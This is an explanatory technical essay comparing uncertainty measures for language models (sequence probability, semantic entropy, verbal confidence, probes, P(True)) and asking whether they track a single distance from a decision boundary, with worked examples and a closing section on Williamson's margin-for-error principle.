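# Agreement among uncertainty measures for language models and what weak agreement implies

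## The question and the four kinds of uncertainty measure

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so people who rely on them want a number for how unsure a model is. An uncertainty measure is any procedure that gives such a number, either for a question or for a particular answer. Confidence is the same scale reversed. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures, and they need not agree.

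In an invented example, someone asks a model which river flows through Baghdad, and it correctly answers, "The Tigris flows through Baghdad". The probabilities it assigned to the successive words multiply to 0.30. The person asks the same question ten more times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and nine of the ten answers name the Tigris, which gives a confidence of 0.90. When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the model answers 95. A small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input puts the chance of a correct answer at 0.55. The four measures therefore give confidences ranging from 0.30 to 0.95 for the same model and question.

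Some of that spread means very little. The 0.30 is the probability of one exact sentence and the 0.55 is an estimated probability of being right, so they need not match. The mismatch wouldn't matter much if the four measures ranked a long list of questions in the same order, but their values tend to correlate only weakly across questions.

Researchers differ on what uncertainty measures capture. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty as innate to a language model "regardless of whether we estimate it", and represents it as the variance of an underlying distribution of responses, which the various methods estimate. On this view, two measures that disagree are imperfect estimates of the same quantity. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues,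 2025) compared four methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and concluded that each one captures a different facet of confidence. It may well be a mistake to infer from this that the measures track no single underlying quantity, such as distance from a decision boundary (the point at which the model's answer would switch). Judging that inference requires knowing exactly what each method computes, because a fair amount of the disagreement follows from the formulas alone.

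### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model handles text as tokens, which are word-pieces of, often, three or four characters. At each token position every layer of the model computes a hidden state, a long vector of activations. A final linear layer turns the last of these vectors into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

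$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until it produces an end marker. $T$ is the sampling temperature. At $T=1$ the model draws from its unchanged probabilities. Lower values favour the most probable tokens, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

Experiments usually need both a low and a higher temperature. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer and ten more at temperature 1 to measure how much the answers vary. For those ten, the model may choose only among its 50 most probable tokens, and only within the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. The second rule can remove a rival answer that holds less than a tenth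 of the probability, so the frequencies of the sampled answers do not exactly match the model's own probabilities.

A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, often with human preferences as the reward (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This further training changes what the probabilities mean. According to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), the reward pushes probability towards the answers people prefer, instead of matching it to how often each answer occurs.

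### AUROC and calibration

Researchers judge an uncertainty measure by whether the answers it flags turn out to be wrong. The usual statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(U_{\text{wrong}}>U_{\text{right}})+\tfrac12 P(U_{\text{wrong}}=U_{\text{right}})$$

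A value of 1 means that every error has a higher uncertainty score than every correct answer, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The value depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all or taking their logarithms doesn't change it as long as the order stays the same.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers: of all the answers with confidence 0.7, 70% should be right. To get a single number, researchers sort $n$ answers into bins $B_b$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

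$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_b)-\text{mean confidence}(B_b)\bigr|$$

Papers calculate ECE differently, so their values aren't directly comparable. Hobelsberger and colleagues use ten equal-width bins. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Tian and colleagues describe a version with squared errors.

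A measure can do perfectly on one of these criteria and fail on the other. Tian and colleagues point out that a system which guesses at random on yes/no questions, and reports 50% confidence each time, has a perfect ECE. Its AUROC is 0.5. Now imagine a model that is right 80% of the time, with a measure that gives 0.51 to every correct answer and 0.50 to every error. The AUROC is 1 and the ECE is about 0.29. (The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the confidence and a 1 for right or a 0 for wrong, penalises both faults at once.)

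The effect of temperature shows why it helps to distinguish calibration from ranking. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF-trained model's probabilities looked badly calibrated, and that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. When questions have two options, this change moves every confidence towards 0.5 without changing how the questions rank by confidence.

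### Logit-based measures

A logit-based measure is a score that researchers compute from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The simplest is sequence probability. For a question $x$ and an answer $s$ made of tokens $s_1,\dots,s_N$, it is the product of the probability of each token given everything before it:

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Each further token multiplies in a factor of at most 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones whatever their content. Length-normalised probability takes the $N$-th root:

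$$\bar p(s\mid x)=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)\Bigr)^{1/N}=\exp\Bigl(\tfrac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)\Bigr)$$

Farquhar and colleagues use the correction and say that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret it as assuming that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on the length of the answer. That is sometimes roughly true, but on trivia questions with short reference answers, a longer answer may be less certain, and the correction then discards that information.

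Token entropy uses the whole distribution at a position and not just the probability of the token the model chose:

$$H_i=-\sum_v p(v\mid s_{<i},x)\,\log p(v\mid s_{<i},x)$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Researchers take its mean or maximum over positions to get one score per answer. All the figures below use natural logarithms, so entropy is in nats.

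The margin is the log-odds between the model's two most probable answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$m=\log\frac{p(a_1\mid x)}{p(a_2\mid x)}$$

In a multiple-choice question where each option is a single letter, the softmax denominators cancel, and at $T=1$ the margin is the difference of two logits, $z_1-z_2$. With free-form text, someone must first decide which strings count as the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues had their models choose among lettered options partly for this reason. If a model hasn't seen the options, it spreads its probability over "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and many other versions, so they would not expect calibrated results.

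Raw sequence probabilities are often tiny, so some papers rescale them. Hobelsberger and colleagues take the negative log-probability, cap it at the 98th percentile of the evaluation set, and scale the result to run from 0 to 1. A question's score therefore depends on which other questions are in the set, and it is not a probability of being correct, although it looks like one.

### Sampling-based measures

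A sampling-based measure scores how much repeated answers to one question differ. The agreement rate is the share of $M$ sampled answers $r_1,\dots,r_M$ that match the most common answer $r_*$:

$$A=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb 1[r_j\equiv r_*]$$

A similar measure, which Xia and colleagues list among the consistency-based methods, subtracts the second most common answer's share of the votes from the most common answer's share. It works like a margin computed from votes instead of probabilities.

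The symbol $\equiv$ hides most of the difficulty, because two answers can differ in every word and mean the same. Semantic entropy deals with this explicitly. It takes three steps:

1. Sample $M$ answers from the model, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another model makes that judgement, either a small one built for the purpose or a general chatbot.
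3. Estimate the probability of each cluster $C_k$ and take the entropy over clusters:

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_k p(C_k\mid x)\log p(C_k\mid x)$$

The cluster probability can come from adding up the sequence probabilities of the answers in it. The discrete version needs no access to token probabilities and uses the share of samples, $p(C_k\mid x)=|C_k|/M$. (The appendix of Xia and colleagues divides by the number of clusters instead of the number of samples. This looks like a misprint, as the resulting "probabilities" need not add up to 1.)

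Agreement rate and semantic entropy are computed from the same samples, but questions with the same agreement rate can have different semantic entropies. If five of ten answers agree, the agreement rate is 0.5. The semantic entropy is 0.69 if the other five share a second answer, and 1.50 if they all differ. With ten answers, the discrete version of semantic entropy can take at most 42 values, because there are only 42 possible combinations of cluster sizes. All questions on which the ten answers agree tie at exactly zero.

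The second step adds errors that don't come from the model under study. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, their entailment classifier was right on 92.7% of them for one dataset and 95.5% for another. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when BSkyB's digital service began sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the reference answer was 1998.

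No measure of this kind can detect an error that the model repeats every time. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten has an agreement rate of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer.

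Sampling-based and logit-based scores also differ in what they measure, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, $U(x)$, while sequence probability measures confidence in one particular answer to it, $C(x,s)$. Both can be low at once. The Baghdad model has low uncertainty about the question, but if the sampler draws the one answer in ten that names the Euphrates, confidence in that answer should also be low. Many papers still use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, and Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) do so openly, for simplicity, in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*.

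### Verbal confidence

Verbal confidence is a number, label or phrase in which the model states how sure it is. Researchers obtain the number by asking for it in the prompt. One example from Hobelsberger and colleagues instructs the model to answer and to "provide your confidence (0–100)". A stated confidence of $c$ gives an uncertainty score of $1-c/100$.

"Verbal confidence" covers several ways of asking a model for its confidence. These can give different numbers for the same question, so the prompt is part of the measure. Tian and colleagues tried prompts that request the answer and the confidence together, and prompts that get the answer first and request a probability in a second round. They also had models list two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability.

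Ordinal labels replace the number with a choice from a fixed list. Tian and colleagues used a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Someone then has to map the labels to probabilities. They did this once with a survey in which 123 people had put numbers on such phrases, and once by computing how often the model was right when it used each label. The choice of mapping matters little for a correlation coefficient that uses only rank order, provided both mappings keep the labels in order.

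A model can also learn from examples to state its confidence in words. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic questions paired with its own answers and a confidence label for each answer. The label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Verbal confidence learned this way may track the difficulty of a type of question more than the model's certainty about a single answer.

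In the answer-or-pass format, the uncertainty score is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it answers. This score depends on both the model's confidence and its threshold for answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a pass earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. An agent that maximises its expected points should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.75 for a penalty of 3. If the prompt doesn't state a penalty, the threshold depends on the model's training, and two models with identical confidence could pass on different questions.

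A model's stated confidence does not give privileged access to what happens inside the model. The model samples the one or two tokens of "95" from a softmax distribution, as it does any other text, and may produce 90 the next time. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of a model that gave a wrong figure for the lowest temperature recorded in Antarctica and, when asked a follow-up question, replied that it was "100% confident".

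### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen label from a model's hidden states. They run the model on many questions, store the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token position, attach a label to each question and fit a logistic regression:

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training the probe adjusts only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. In the Baghdad case, $w\cdot h+b=0.2$ would give the 0.55.

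The choice of label determines what the probe estimates. If the label is correctness, $\hat y$ is the probability that the answer is right. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, use semantic entropy instead. They sample ten answers per question and split the questions into "high" and "low" groups at the threshold that minimizes squared deviation within the groups. The probe then predicts which group a question belongs to. They argue that a model's hidden states should encode semantic entropy because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. The method needs no answer key, and no repeated sampling once the probe is trained. They read the hidden state either at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or at the last token of the answer before the end marker.

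If a model repeats a common misconception on every draw, a perfect correctness probe would give the answer a correctness score near 0, while a perfect semantic entropy probe would output low entropy, which most users would take as a sign of confidence. Both probes could read the same hidden state at the same layer and predict their own labels accurately. Weak agreement between two probes is therefore not, by itself, evidence that either is noisy.

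Other labels fall in between. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, on the success rate over 30 sampled answers. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 with the opposite label. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the new output, so their predictor is more than a probe in the strict sense. Farquhar and colleagues built a lighter version as a baseline, training a logistic regression on the final hidden state to predict whether the answer was correct.

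### P(True) and other mixtures

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when someone asks about its own answer. The prompt shows the question and a proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends just where the letter should come. Researchers then read off the probability of the letter A:

$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{“A”}\mid x,\,a,\,\text{true-or-false prompt})$$

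This method combines two kinds of measure. The model answers a question about its own answer, as in verbal elicitation, but the score comes from token probabilities rather than from a number the model writes. The method also avoids the problem of paraphrases, because only the probabilities of two letters matter.

Papers compute P(True) in several ways. Kadavath and colleagues got better results when they also showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them, which makes the measure partly sampling-based. Farquhar and colleagues put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, with each answer labeled true or false, so their version learns from labels much as a probe does. Tian and colleagues worked with commercial models whose token probabilities they could not see, so they asked the true-or-false question repeatedly and counted the replies. For the same reason,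 their "Label prob." figures, which they describe as the model's conditional probability, are agreement rates over ten samples and not a logit-based measure.

Other measures deliberately combine different kinds of information. CoCoA, which Hobelsberger and colleagues tested, multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to other sampled answers. The standard version of semantic entropy uses both samples and token probabilities. When two measures share an input like this, some of their correlation comes from that shared input.

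Lin and colleagues introduced verbal elicitation in 2022, calling it "verbalized probability", and Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) the same year. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and a journal version followed in 2024.

### Ten answers about Baghdad

To keep the arithmetic easy in the river example, suppose the model can produce only six sentences, each word is one token, and the frequencies in the ten draws match the model's probabilities exactly.

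| Sampled answer | Times drawn | Sequence probability | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tigris flows through Baghdad | 3 | 0.30 | Tigris |
| The Tigris runs through Baghdad | 2 | 0.20 | Tigris |
| Baghdad lies on the Tigris | 2 | 0.20 | Tigris |
| It is the Tigris | 1 | 0.10 | Tigris |
| That would be the Tigris | 1 | 0.10 | Tigris |
| The Euphrates flows through Baghdad | 1 | 0.10 | Euphrates |

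Nine of the ten answers name the Tigris, so the agreement rate is 0.9. Anyone who counts only identical strings gets 0.3. With clusters of nine and one, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.095+0.230\approx 0.33$$

The entropy over the six distinct sentences is 1.70, about five times the semantic entropy of 0.33, and the entire difference comes from wording. Kuhn and colleagues make the same point with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 and the semantic entropy is again 0.33.

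The greedy answer is the first sentence in the table. Its five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.83, 0.60, 1 and 1, which multiply to the 0.30 in the opening example. The length-normalised probability is 0.79. "The" and "flows", which affect only the phrasing, contribute 85% of the total negative log-probability. "Tigris", the only token that identifies the river, contributes 15%. Token entropy also peaks at the first word, where the uncertainty is only about how to begin the sentence. It is 1.09 there and 0.45 at the name of the river.

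The margin between the Tigris and the Euphrates is $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. The margin between the two most probable sentences is only 0.41, and it measures the model's preference for "flows" over "runs".

If the prompt had required a one-word answer and the model's split between the rivers had stayed the same, "Tigris" would have had a sequence probability of 0.90, and the semantic entropy would still have been 0.33. An instruction about style can therefore triple the sequence probability without changing the semantic entropy. Sequence probability also gives "It is the Tigris" and "The Euphrates flows through Baghdad" the same score of 0.10, although only the second is wrong.

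Semantic entropy has its own weakness because it depends on how the entailment classifier groups the answers. A strict classifier might not put "Baghdad lies on the Tigris" in the same cluster as the first sentence, since a city can lie on a river that never runs through it. The clusters would then hold seven, two and one answers, and the semantic entropy would rise from 0.33 to 0.80 without any change in the language model.

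## What distance from a decision boundary could mean

The Baghdad model answers "Tigris" because it gives that river more probability than the Euphrates. If rewording the question moved enough probability from one to the other, the answer would switch. Uncertainty can be thought of as closeness to that switch, in which case the four kinds of measure might all be rough estimates of the same distance. Defining that distance requires a boundary and a rule for measuring from it, and researchers have used several of each.

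### Which boundary

The most literal boundary separates answer A from answer B. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which its two most probable outputs tie. They note that this definition also works when there are more than two possible outputs, because a boundary between many classes is the union of all such pairwise ties.

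Their definition treats every complete sequence of tokens as its own class. By their count, a Qwen-3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and sequences of up to 32,768 tokens has about $10^{169{,}790}$ decision regions. Nobody can list that many regions, so they sample a limited number of outputs and square the difference in log-probability between the two most probable ones. Regions this fine separate different wordings of the same answer as well as different answers, so in the Baghdad example the nearest tie is between "flows" and "runs" rather than between the two rivers.

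A model that is allowed to abstain also has a boundary between answering and abstaining. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, that boundary is at a confidence of 0.75. At 0.80, the model is close to abstaining but far from choosing a different answer. With two options and a confidence of 0.50, it has no preference between A and B and is exactly on the boundary between them, but it is well inside the region where it should abstain, so its decision to abstain would be quite firm.

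The boundary between correct and incorrect answers depends partly on the world. If a country moves its capital, a correct answer about the capital becomes wrong even though none of the model's hidden states change.

Benchmarks use different boundaries too, sometimes within one study. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) test 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks, each with its own definition of a good response. For short factual questions, they exclude abstentions and label the other responses correct or incorrect. For questions about entities that don't exist, a response is good if it rejects the false premise. When the model works from a supplied document, a single unsupported statement makes the response bad, even if that statement is true. A measure could do well on one task and badly on another only because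 the boundary has changed.

### How to measure the distance

The margin $m$ is zero when the two most probable answers tie and grows as one becomes more probable than the other, so it is a distance on the scale of the model's output.

The geometric distance is a length in the space of hidden states. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the output vectors of two single-token answers, meaning the rows of weights that turn $h$ into the logits $z_A$ and $z_B$. The states at which the two logits are equal form a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the distance from $h$ to it is

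$$d_{AB}=\frac{|z_A-z_B|}{\lVert w_A-w_B\rVert}$$

If A and B are the two most probable answers and $T=1$, the numerator is the margin. When every question is a choice between the letters A and B, the denominator is constant, so the margin and the distance rank the questions identically. The rankings can differ when the answers vary between questions. For example, if two questions both have a margin of 2, but the output vectors for "Tigris" and "Euphrates" are 1 apart and those for "yes" and "no" are 2 apart, the distances are 2 and 1.

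*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a full vocabulary, the formula gives only a lower bound on the distance to the region where a particular rival token wins, because a third token may be ahead of both at the point where the two tie. The smallest of the pairwise distances is still the exact distance to the nearest boundary, which need not be the boundary with the runner-up. For example, if the runner-up is 2 nats behind and its output vector is 1 away from the winner's, the boundary with it is at distance 2. If another token is 3 nats behind and its output vector is 3 away, the boundary with that token is at distance 1.

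Liu and colleagues turned this into an uncertainty measure for written reasoning. At each step they divided the distances by the length of the hidden state and averaged them over a set of rival tokens, then averaged the results over all steps. On commonsense questions answered by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, responses with errors tended to lie closer to the boundaries. The AUROC was 0.686 with only the top rival at each step, 0.692 with the top 1,000 and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary, so the number of boundaries made little difference. Perplexity, the inverse of length-normalised probability, reached 0.632. The average covers every token of the reasoning, including those that only affect the phrasing, so it is not a distance between two answers to the question. They report that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions with answers of a few tokens.

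The formula for $d_{AB}$ also does not account for the final normalisation. Most current language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the output layer. Doubling the state before that step leaves the probabilities unchanged but doubles the distance to any boundary through the origin. Measuring distance before the rescaling can therefore give a different ranking from measuring it afterwards.

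Another candidate is the smallest perturbation that flips the answer. If $a(h_\ell)$ is the answer the model gives when the hidden state at layer $\ell$ is $h_\ell$, this is

$$\delta_\ell=\min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : a(h_\ell+\delta)\neq a(h_\ell)\}$$

At the final layer, for a one-token answer, the size of the smallest change that alters the answer equals the distance to the nearest decision boundary. A change at an earlier layer still has to pass through the remaining layers, which can amplify or dampen it, and there is no simple formula for the smallest one. Researchers have to search for a change that alters the answer, and can rarely be sure that a smaller one doesn't exist.

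Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the natural measure of a prompt's distance from a decision boundary is the number of edits needed to reach it. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (2022) took this approach with a much simpler system, a naive Bayes classifier that assigns short stretches of DNA to genomes. It defines one score as the fewest steps from an input to the boundary, and another as the similarity between an input's classification and those of its 404 neighbours. An input with one neighbour that gets a different label would be at the boundary by the step count, even though the other 403 share its label. The step count may also add little to the other scores, since nearly every input in that system is at or near the boundary.

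The flip rate is the share of trials in which the answer changes. Under resampling, the question stays fixed and the model samples a new answer, so the expected flip rate is one minus the probability of the top answer. Under paraphrase, the wording changes and the model gives its greedy answer each time, so the flip rate depends on how far the rewording moves the margin. If there are two possible answers and paraphrases shift the log-odds by normally distributed amounts with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the flip rate is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $m$ is the margin and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A question with a margin of 2 and $\sigma=2$ flips in 16% of paraphrases, while one with a margin of 1 and $\sigma=0.5$ flips in only 2%, despite its smaller margin.

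The signed distance to a probe's hyperplane looks like the geometric distance but concerns a different surface:

$$s=\frac{w\cdot h+b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ belong to the probe and are the same for every question, so $s$ ranks the questions exactly as the probe's output does. In the Baghdad case $w\cdot h+b$ is 0.2, and if $w$ has length 0.5, the hidden state is 0.4 from the hyperplane, on the "correct" side. The hyperplane of a correctness probe contains the states that the probe scores at 50%, and the language model's answer need not change there. The sign is important because the probe strongly predicts an error for a state far out on the "incorrect" side, and the absolute distance would make that state look as safe as one equally far out on the "correct" side.

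None of these distances accounts for how unusual the input is. A linear classifier can place an input unlike any in its training data far from every boundary and give its predicted class a very high probability. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) therefore treats distance to the training set and distance to the decision boundary as separate sources of uncertainty, along with the number of correctly predicted matches in the training set.

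### A question or one answer to it

A distance can also describe either a question or one sampled answer to it. Agnimo and colleagues choose the question and treat a score for a single response as a proxy. They add that uncertainty in language generation has no universally accepted definition, and that different measures may approximate different properties of the model's distribution of responses.

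When a question has two possible answers, the absolute log-odds $|m|$ describes the question as a whole. The log-odds of a given answer is $+|m|$ if that answer is the more probable one and $-|m|$ if it is the less probable one.

Suppose a model splits its probability 0.90 to 0.10 on one question and 0.60 to 0.40 on another. By any question-level measure, it is more certain about the first. But if the sampler draws the less probable answer to the first question and the more probable answer to the second, the answer-level confidences are 0.10 and 0.60, which reverses the order. An experiment that compares question-level entropy with the probability of a sampled answer will therefore find some disagreement even if it computes both perfectly. With greedy decoding, both levels give the same order because the model always produces its top answer.

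### Two possible answers

The idea of a single distance works best when a question has exactly two possible answers, each one token long, and the measures score the top answer. The probability of that answer is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|m|}}$$

At temperature 1, $p$ is also the expected share of samples that match the more likely answer. The expected flip rate is $1-p$, the chance that two independent samples agree is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and the entropy is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. All of these depend only on $\lvert m\rvert$.

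| Margin $\lvert m\rvert$ | Top probability and expected agreement | Chance that two samples agree | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

As the margin grows, agreement always rises and entropy always falls, so all these measures rank any list of such questions in the same order of certainty. For questions of this kind, it makes sense to talk about "the" distance from the decision boundary.

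The sampling procedure affects how the agreement rate relates to the margin. With ten samples, the agreement rate is the share of samples that match the most common answer, which isn't always the more probable one. So when the margin is zero, the average agreement rate is 0.62 rather than 0.50, though it still rises with the margin. The 0.9 cut-off that Farquhar and colleagues use in sampling has a bigger effect, because it removes the rival answer altogether at any margin above 2.20. Questions above that margin all have an agreement rate of 1, however much their margins differ.

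The arithmetic doesn't cover verbal confidence or probes. Either might follow $|m|$ closely, but that would depend on the trained model or probe, and only an experiment could establish it.

### More than two answers

A distribution over two answers is fully described by one probability, so any sensible measure of its uncertainty has to be a function of that probability. Describing a distribution over four answers takes three probabilities, so a single score discards some information, and different measures discard different information.

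A model might give the three possible answers to one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the four possible answers to another question probabilities of 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. The top two answers to the first question are nearly tied. The top answer to the second is well ahead of the others, but it has less than half of the probability.

To the measures already defined it's worth adding one that works directly on probabilities. *Unmask the State* (2026) defines the distance to a decision boundary as the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the model's distribution and one in which some other token draws level with the favourite. The nearest such distribution gives both tokens the average of their two probabilities and leaves all the others unchanged. If the top two have probabilities $p_1$ and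 $p_2$, the distance is

$$\gamma=p_1\ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2}+p_2\ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

| Measure | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.45, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 | Less certain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.81 | The close race |
| KL distance to a tie | 0.00005 | 0.05 | The close race |
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | The one with a favourite |
| Chance that two samples agree | 0.49 | 0.31 | The one with a favourite |
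| Entropy (nats) | 0.74 | 1.29 | The one with a favourite |

The measures in this table rank the two questions in opposite orders, even though each is calculated exactly, without noise, from the same known probabilities.

The better order depends on what someone wants to know. If the probabilities are accurate, the top answer is right 50% of the time on the first question and 45% on the second, so someone looking for likely errors should worry more about the second. The margin is more useful for finding which answer a slight rewording might change. Adding just over 0.02 to the runner-up's logit flips the first answer, while flipping the second takes more than 0.81.

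The measures also don't divide cleanly into two groups. Compare an even split between two answers with a distribution that gives one answer 0.60 and four others 0.10 each. The second has the higher top probability, which suggests more certainty, but also the higher entropy (1.23 nats against 0.69), which suggests less. Even the margin and the KL distance can conflict, although both are zero at exactly the same ties. A split of 0.70 to 0.30 has a smaller margin than a distribution with one answer at 0.30 and seven at 0.10 (0.85 against 1.10), but a larger KL distance (0.082 against 0.052). This happens because the KL distance also depends on the combined probability of the top two answers.

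Geometric distance is also only loosely related to the top probability. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) calculates bounds for an image classifier whose inputs lie 5 units from the decision boundaries on average. Any input at least 3 units away must have a top probability of at least 60%. For an input exactly 3 units away, the upper bound is about 95%, so the distance alone leaves a wide range of possible top probabilities.

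These examples were easy to find because the probabilities could be chosen freely, so they can't show how often real questions behave this way. If nearly all the probability for each question in a dataset lies on two answers, the rankings will be close to those in the two-answer case.

### Williamson's margin for error

So far the boundary has been something that an outside observer measures. Verbal confidence raises the question of what a system can tell about its own position, and philosophers have a well-known argument about that. In a book published in 2000, Timothy Williamson argued that knowledge needs a margin for error. (His margin has nothing to do with the log-odds $m$.)

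In his example, Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall and can't judge its height to the nearest inch. He knows the tree isn't 60 or 6,000 inches tall, but for all he knows it is 665. More generally, if the tree is $i+1$ inches tall, he doesn't know that it isn't $i$ inches tall.

To state the principle, let $v$ be a parameter such as the height of the tree, $C$ a condition that depends only on $v$, and $c$ a small positive number. Then for all cases $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

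$$\text{if } |v(\alpha)-v(\beta)|<c \text{ and one can know in } \alpha \text{ that } C \text{ holds, then } C \text{ holds in } \beta$$

"Can know" is short for Williamson's "is in a position to know", which means that nothing prevents a person from knowing something, even if they haven't yet considered it.

He derives the principle from two main assumptions. Knowledge has to be safe from error, so a person who knows that $C$ holds doesn't falsely believe it in any close case. And people have a limited ability to tell values of $v$ apart, so a person who believes that $C$ holds could easily have believed it at a slightly different value. For example, if a tree is exactly 50 feet tall, someone might correctly believe that it is at most 50 feet tall. But they could easily have believed the same of a tree an inch taller and been wrong, so their belief isn't knowledge, even though it is true.

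The principle also applies to a person's own feelings. Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, one can know that it does. Even feeling cold, which seems a good candidate, isn't luminous according to an argument that Weatherson states compactly. In the example, someone is freezing at dawn and warms up very slowly until they feel hot at noon. If they can always know that they feel cold when they do, and whatever they can know also holds in all very similar cases, then feeling cold at one moment implies feeling cold at the next. It would follow, step by step, that they still feel cold at noon. Since they don't, there must be a moment when they feel cold and can't know it. Weatherson adds that counterexamples found this way are always borderline cases.

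For the same reason, an agent can know something without knowing that they know it. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, imagines three positions in a row, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and an agent who can rule out every position except their own and those next to it. At $x$, the agent can rule out $z$ and so knows "I am at $x$ or $y$". At $y$, the agent can't rule out any position and so doesn't know this. Since the agent at $x$ can't rule out being at $y$, they don't know that they know it. If the three positions were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the agent knows it, given their evidence at $x$, is one half. In larger models of the same kind, this probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

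### Applying the principle to a model's self-reports

Applying the principle to a language model requires specifying the condition that the model reports, an ordering of cases by similarity, and a threshold for "similar enough". Suppose the condition is that the margin is at least 2, the similar cases are paraphrases of the question, and the threshold is a difference in margin of less than 0.5. A report of "my margin is at least 2" could then express knowledge only if the margin is 2.5 or more. Between 2 and 2.5, the report would be true but unreliable. It is far from obvious that a model's output expresses knowledge at all, but the point about reliability doesn't depend on that. If a report is an imprecise measurement of some quantity, it is least trustworthy near the value that separates one report from another.

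This doesn't require a single number that orders all cases for all conditions. The parameter $v$ can be the height of a tree for one condition and a feeling of cold for another, and Williamson allows $c$ to depend on the condition. He also allows the necessary margin to vary with place and direction, as when a prevailing wind blows a person from $x$ to $y$ more easily than from $y$ to $x$. This relation isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, because distances are symmetric. The example with three positions needs only a list of which positions are neighbours.

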